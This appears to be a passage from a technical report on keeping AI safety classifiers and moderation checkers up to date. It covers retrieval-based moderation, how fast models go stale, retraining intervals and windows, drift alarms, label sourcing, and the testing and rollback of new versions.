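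Some developers combine the two approaches. The larger classifier in *BabelSafe* (2026) can read rules from its prompt, but its developers still simulated a policy update by training it again. They held back 10% of the rules, then trained the model on those rules and about five examples of each earlier rule.

Sandoval and Topcu instead first try correcting the classifier's output without retraining it. Their system uses the same estimators that detect drift to find the verdicts most likely to be wrong, then changes those verdicts. In their simulated deployment, this repaired most episodes of drift, and they fine-tuned the classifier only for the rest.

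### Moderation by labelled examples

An operator can also express a policy as a collection of past decisions. *Class-RAG* (2024), an early system of this kind, has a library of 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples, each with a label and an explanation. It retrieves examples similar to each new message and gives them to the classifier. The operator can respond to a new threat by adding examples to the library.

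Lu and colleagues extended this approach to the RedNote posts whose labels changed under a revised policy. A model trained on 100,000 annotated posts turns each new post into a short structured description, keeping the phrases that might break a rule. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and if the new post meets it, the case counts as a vote for its label. The new post gets the label with the most votes.

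Suppose nine cases qualify, six labelled "low risk" and three "safe", so the post is rated low risk. If a new exemption changes four of the six to "safe", the vote becomes seven to two for "safe" and the post passes, without a change to any model. Lu and colleagues report that the method beat prompting, fine-tuning and other retrieval methods under both policies, with precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1% on individual risk levels.

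People still have to relabel the library. The revision changed a fifth of the posts in the dataset, and if it changed the same share of the library, that would mean about 8,000 new labels. Retraining a classifier would need new labels too, so updating the library mainly avoids the work of training and testing.

Using examples can take more time and money than using rules. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the written policy in the prompt with past decisions, Gemini 3.5 scored almost the same, 0.59 against 0.60. But the examples made open models more than six times slower and roughly tripled the cost and time for commercial ones. Lu and colleagues avoid much of this added time and cost by counting votes instead of having a language model read the cases.

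Their method also sends a post to a person when no case in the library is similar enough to vote. This won't catch a new harm that closely resembles safe posts, because the safe cases will vote to label it safe. The method also relies on a fixed model to write the descriptions, and that model could leave out a new insult it doesn't recognise.

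## How often should a checker be retrained?

Replacing documents, rules or labelled examples keeps part of a checker current, but the knowledge in its weights still goes out of date. Eventually the operator has to retrain it or switch to a newer model. The best interval depends on how quickly the harm from its errors grows and how much an update costs. Few operators of AI checkers have published either figure, so most of the evidence comes from machine learning models used for other tasks, such as predicting clicks on ads or detecting malware. Some of those models benefit from daily updates, while others stay accurate for years.

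### How fast models in service lose accuracy

Companies that predict clicks on ads update their models often, because even small gains matter at their scale. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes training models on one day of data and testing them on the days that followed. Training daily instead of weekly reduced the prediction error by about 1%. Combining decision trees with logistic regression helped more, reducing the error by more than 3% compared with either alone.

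Newer click-prediction models also go stale within days. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes a test in which researchers froze a model's weights for up to four days but kept giving it each user's latest history. The model's advantage over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. The researchers now fine-tune it every day on the latest three days of data. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reports that, on data from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, accuracy fell between updates and recovered sharply after each one.

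Old inputs can do more harm per day of delay than old weights. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), a six-month-old model lost 3.40 points of its gain, or about 0.02 points per day, while using five-day-old summaries of users' behaviour reduced the gain by 0.38 points, or about 0.08 per day. The paper concludes that an old model does much more damage, but it is comparing a six-month delay with a five-day one. For a checker that reads documents, a week's delay in updating the documents could likewise do more harm than a week's delay in retraining.

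Other models last much longer but can fail abruptly. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard model types on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on a year of data ending on a random date, then compared its error at a later date with its error when it was new. The models got worse in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs, though this figure doesn't show by how much. One neural network was accurate for a year before it began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data.

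Vela and colleagues argue that changes in the data alone can't explain the decline. This seems too strong, because a fixed model's average error can change only if the cases or the right answers change. But they excluded datasets with abrupt changes, so their results support the narrower claim that an operator can't tell from a quick look at the data which model will fail, or when.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured the decline on six tasks by training models on data from earlier years and testing them on data from later ones. The scores below are accuracy, except those for deaths in hospital, which are AUC.

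| Task | Training years | Later years | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a student in a yearbook photo | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |

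The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. None of twelve alternative training methods consistently beat ordinary training, so operators can't rely on a special method to avoid updates. The benchmark can't show how common such declines are, because Yao and colleagues chose only tasks where performance fell.

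### Why random test sets hide the decline

To find out how quickly a checker ages, an operator has to test it on cases newer than its training data. Many researchers instead shuffle all their examples and set some aside for testing. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that this practice had inflated the published scores of malware detectors.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues' extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin, a well-known detector, had an F1 of 0.85 on shuffled data. When the researchers trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, its F1 was 0.47. The F1 of a neural network given the same information about each app fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

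Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Shuffling puts some members of almost every family in the training data, so the test includes few families the detector hasn't seen. Once deployed, the detector faces families written after it was trained. A safety classifier's test set can have the same flaw if copies of one jailbreak end up in both the training and test data.

The mix of cases in a test also affects the score. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in their test from 10% to 90%, the F1 score of one version of the Drebin detector rose from 0.39 to 0.80, although the detector had not improved.

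A single score for the whole period also doesn't show when the decline happened. Drebin's average F1 was 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. A detector for malicious PDF files stayed stable throughout its ten-week test. A retraining interval that suits one checker may therefore be far too long or too short for another.

### How much old data to keep

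When operators retrain a checker, they also have to decide how far back its training data should go. Learning theory gives a rough answer. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, start from a standard result, which, leaving out constant factors, is

error ≈ √(d/r) + rD

Here r is the length of the window, or the number of recent examples in the training data, d is the complexity of the model, and D is the most that the data can change from one example to the next. The first term is the error from having too few examples. It halves when the window is four times as long, and it is larger for complex models, which need more examples. The second term is the error from old examples. The oldest comes from about r steps ago, so the data may have changed by as much as rD since then.

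The best window is the length at which one more example would reduce the first term by as much as it adds to the second. Adding an example reduces the first term by about √d ÷ (2r^(3/2)) and adds D to the second. Setting these equal gives

r^(3/2) = √d ÷ (2D)

r = (d ÷ 4D²)^(1/3)

At this length, the total error is proportional to (dD)^(1/3). If the data change eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length and the error doubles. For example, with d = 10, the best window is about 2,900 examples when D = 0.00001 and about 730 when D = 0.00008.

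Operators rarely know D, and a large language model has no useful value for d. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm finds a window without requiring D. It starts with the newest data and keeps doubling the window while the longer and shorter windows agree to within the expected random error. A simpler way to apply the idea would be to train versions of the checker on the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months of data, then compare them on recent cases excluded from all their training data.

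The formula assumes that older data is always less relevant, which is wrong if the same conditions come back. Vela and colleagues trained one network on three months of weather data and another on a full year. The network trained on three months had larger seasonal errors. A moderation model trained only on summer data might have similar trouble with an election in November.

A window also treats all old examples alike. If a policy revision changes the labels of a fifth of the examples, the operator should relabel those but can keep the rest. Examples of old attacks are worth keeping even if the attacks have become rare, because attackers can reuse them.

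### Choosing the interval

An operator has to balance two costs, which *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) defines as the staleness cost of keeping an old model and the cost of retraining it. Suppose that an update costs C and that the monthly cost of the extra errors starts at zero and grows by g every month. After t months, the extra errors cost gt a month. Over an interval of T months they add up to gT²/2, so the average monthly cost, including the update, is

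C/T + gT/2

Waiting longer makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2C/g)

Suppose a checker reviews 100,000 cases a month, its error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every month, and each error costs $10. The checker then makes 100 more errors each month than the month before, which raises the monthly cost by $1,000, so g is $1,000. If an update costs $20,000, the best interval between updates is √(2 × 20,000 ÷ 1,000) = √40, or about 6.3 months.

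| Interval | Updates, per month | Extra errors, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $6,667 | $1,500 | $8,167 |
| 6.3 months | $3,162 | $3,162 | $6,325 |
| 9 months | $2,222 | $4,500 | $6,722 |
| 12 months | $1,667 | $6,000 | $7,667 |

The total changes little near the best interval, and waiting nine months raises it only 6% above the minimum. A rough estimate of g is therefore good enough. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of an update, so that cost has to fall to a quarter before it makes sense to update twice as often.

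Delays in preparing an update add to the cost but don't change the best retraining interval. If preparation takes two months, the training data is already two months old when the checker enters service, which adds 2g, or $2,000, to every month's cost. Fine-tuning on new examples may also leave much of the base model's old knowledge in place, so the cost of extra errors may not return to zero after an update.

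The formula assumes that the checker will stay in service indefinitely. If the operator plans to replace it after N months, one update halfway through saves gN²/4. With the same figures, the saving exceeds the $20,000 cost only if N is more than about nine.

### Sudden changes

The calculation works reasonably well when many small changes make errors grow steadily, but not when one large change causes a sudden jump. Suppose a law changes a month after an update and the resulting errors cost $10,000 a month. Waiting 5.3 months for the next scheduled update would cost $53,000, while an immediate update would cost $20,000.

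If the operator knows the date of a change in advance, as is usually the case for laws and company policies, it can prepare an update for that day. New attacks come without notice, so the operator needs some kind of alarm. Even with an alarm, an immediate update may not help much, because there are few examples of the new attack to train on. In the window formula, a small r makes the first term large.

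### Fixed schedules and alarms

In Dasari's *When to Retrain* (2026), fixed schedules beat automatic alarms in most conditions. Each simulated run had a limited number of retrainings and a change halfway through. The alarms went off either when the recent error rate passed a threshold or when ADWIN, which compares older and newer error rates, detected a change. The table shows accuracy after the change on artificial data, for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

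| When the model was retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| After an error-rate alarm | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| After an ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error-rate alarm usually went off too early and used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the change, when they didn't help. ADWIN went off too rarely when the change was gradual, using only 30% of its retrainings. The alarms did better when conditions switched back and forth, but that advantage was not statistically significant.

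The error-rate alarm could probably have done better with a higher threshold. It went off when the error rate over the latest 200 cases exceeded 27%, and the normal rate was 23.8%. Chance alone typically moves a 200-case average by about three points, so false alarms were almost certain. The study also used a simple linear model that received every correct label immediately. Few checkers get labels that way, and late labels would slow the alarms further.

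Dasari found that when updates are slow, some scheduled ones may not run. In one setting, an update took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500. Since the system couldn't start an update while another was in progress, it skipped every second one. In another set of runs, where the model also learned a little from every labelled case, full retraining made almost no difference.

Alarms also don't factor in the cost of an update. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on electricity prices. The best number of retrainings was zero when the cost of retraining was high and five or six when it was low, but an ADWIN alarm led to an average of one in both cases. The paper's own method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and a retrained one, then compares the expected costs. It had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets.

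Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a system to decide when to update a model that predicts flight delays. The model had an F1 of 0.21 with this system and 0.17 with a fixed schedule, and the system made far fewer updates. This is weak evidence, because the model was hardly better than chance under any policy. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late would have given an F1 of about 0.30.

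A sensible starting point for most checkers is a fixed schedule, with extra updates for known rule changes and confirmed failures. Sangfor already updates its guardrail only after staff confirm a failure, which avoids wasting updates on false alarms. Dasari suggests combining a schedule with alarms but didn't test the combination.

### Forgetting and continued pretraining

Training a model on new data can damage what it learned from old data. *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in click prediction. When a feature doesn't appear in the new data, the model's representation of it stays the same while the rest of the model changes, and predictions that depend on it get worse. To counter this, the researchers replay old examples with those features. A safety classifier updated on each month's traffic could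 similarly get worse at detecting a rare threat that hadn't appeared for a while.

Adding examples of correct verdicts teaches a checker to handle those cases, but gives it little general knowledge of recent events. For that, developers need continued pretraining, which means training an existing language model on new text. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that models forgot significantly less when just 1% of the training text was old text. They needed more old text when the new text was in German than when it was similar to the original English collection.

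*TiC-LM* (2025) tested continued pretraining over a much longer period, using 114 monthly collections of web pages. With replay and a suitable schedule for the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights), the updated model almost matched models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computing power. This fits the earlier TimeLMs result that quarterly updates caused no serious forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (2026) presents a new method for finding the right balance.

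The main result of *TiC-LM* is about perplexity, not recall of individual facts. Replay may worsen a checker's knowledge of current facts, because old web pages repeat old facts. Text that says Janet Yellen chairs the Federal Reserve helps the model retain its English and its knowledge of banking, but also strengthens an outdated belief. Adding dates to the training text, as Dhingra and colleagues did, might help, though no published study appears to have tested replay with dated text in a checker.

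### Where the labels come from

Labels are often the largest cost of an update. Kan and colleagues compared monthly updates that used different numbers of newly labelled apps, scoring each by its average F1 over four years.

| Apps labelled each month | Total labels | Drebin | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
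| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, or about 40 a month, gave almost half the benefit of labelling them all. The researchers chose the apps the detector was least certain about. An outdated checker can be confidently wrong about facts that have since changed, so an operator should also label some cases at random and some that involve recent changes.

Language models can provide cheaper labels, but an older model's labels pass its outdated knowledge on to the new checker. For example, a model trained before the release of claude-sonnet-5-5 might label code that uses this name as faulty. A new code reviewer trained on such labels would learn to reject a valid name, even if its own pretraining data included the release. Testing the reviewer against the same old model's labels would then score this mistake as correct.

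As a precaution, operators can give the labelling model current documents and have people label the cases that depend on recent facts. They should also record which model produced each label and when. If a fact changes or the labelling model turns out to be wrong, they can then find the affected examples without relabelling everything.

### Thresholds and scores after an update

A retrained checker can need a new threshold even if it has become more accurate. Suppose the old version scored one in 1,000 harmless requests above 0.8, and the new version scores five in 1,000 above 0.8. If the operator keeps the threshold at 0.8, false alarms on harmless requests will increase fivefold. Choosing a new threshold takes a large sample, because even 10,000 harmless requests should produce only about ten false alarms at the original rate.

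Updates also make it hard to compare one month's results with the next. Suppose that the old checker flagged 2.0% of messages in March and the new one flagged 3.0% in April. To find out whether behaviour got worse, the operator can run the old checker on April's messages too. If it flags 2.2% of them, the increase has two parts:

- Change in the messages: 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.2 points
- Change in the checker: 3.0 − 2.2 = 0.8 points

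Most of the apparent increase in harm would then come from the update. The same method works for an LLM judge if the operator keeps a set of answers and has both versions grade them. This comparison shows how the verdicts differ but not which version is right, so people still need to check some of the verdicts.

Operators who rent a model may know less about what changed. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that OpenAI had not released benchmark results for every update to its GPT models. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who studied the models, said it was hard to tell in general whether they were getting better or worse. *Tracking Adaptation Time*, by Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, proposes measures to distinguish a model's failure to adapt from data becoming more difficult.

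### Testing the new version and keeping the old one

Before replacing a checker, an operator can run a regression test, which tries the new version on a fixed set of cases with known answers. The set should include old threats, as Sangfor's tests do, and mistakes that earlier updates fixed. The operator should score each group separately so that a large gain on one can't hide a loss on another. Someone also has to review the answers from time to time. Otherwise, a test that still lists China as the most populous country will reject a new checker for correctly answering India.

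The operator can then run both versions on live cases while only the old one's verdicts take effect. If the verdict is simply "safe" or "harmful", people need to label only the cases on which the versions disagree, because wherever they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Suppose that they disagree on 300 of 10,000 cases, and people find that the new version is right on 210 and the old one on 90. The new version's accuracy is then higher by

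(210 − 90) ÷ 10,000 = 1.2 percentage points

Comparing two versions this way takes little work, but it can't reveal mistakes they share, such as relying on the same outdated fact. Finding those mistakes requires checking a random sample of the cases where the versions agree, or using test questions about recent changes.

Some problems appear only once the new version is in use. The operator can limit the damage by sending it a small share of the traffic first and by keeping the old model, prompt and threshold together so that they can be restored quickly. Restoring the old version also brings back its mistakes, so this is a temporary fix. If the model is rented, the operator can restore it only until the provider retires it, as Anthropic did with claude-sonnet-4-20250514.
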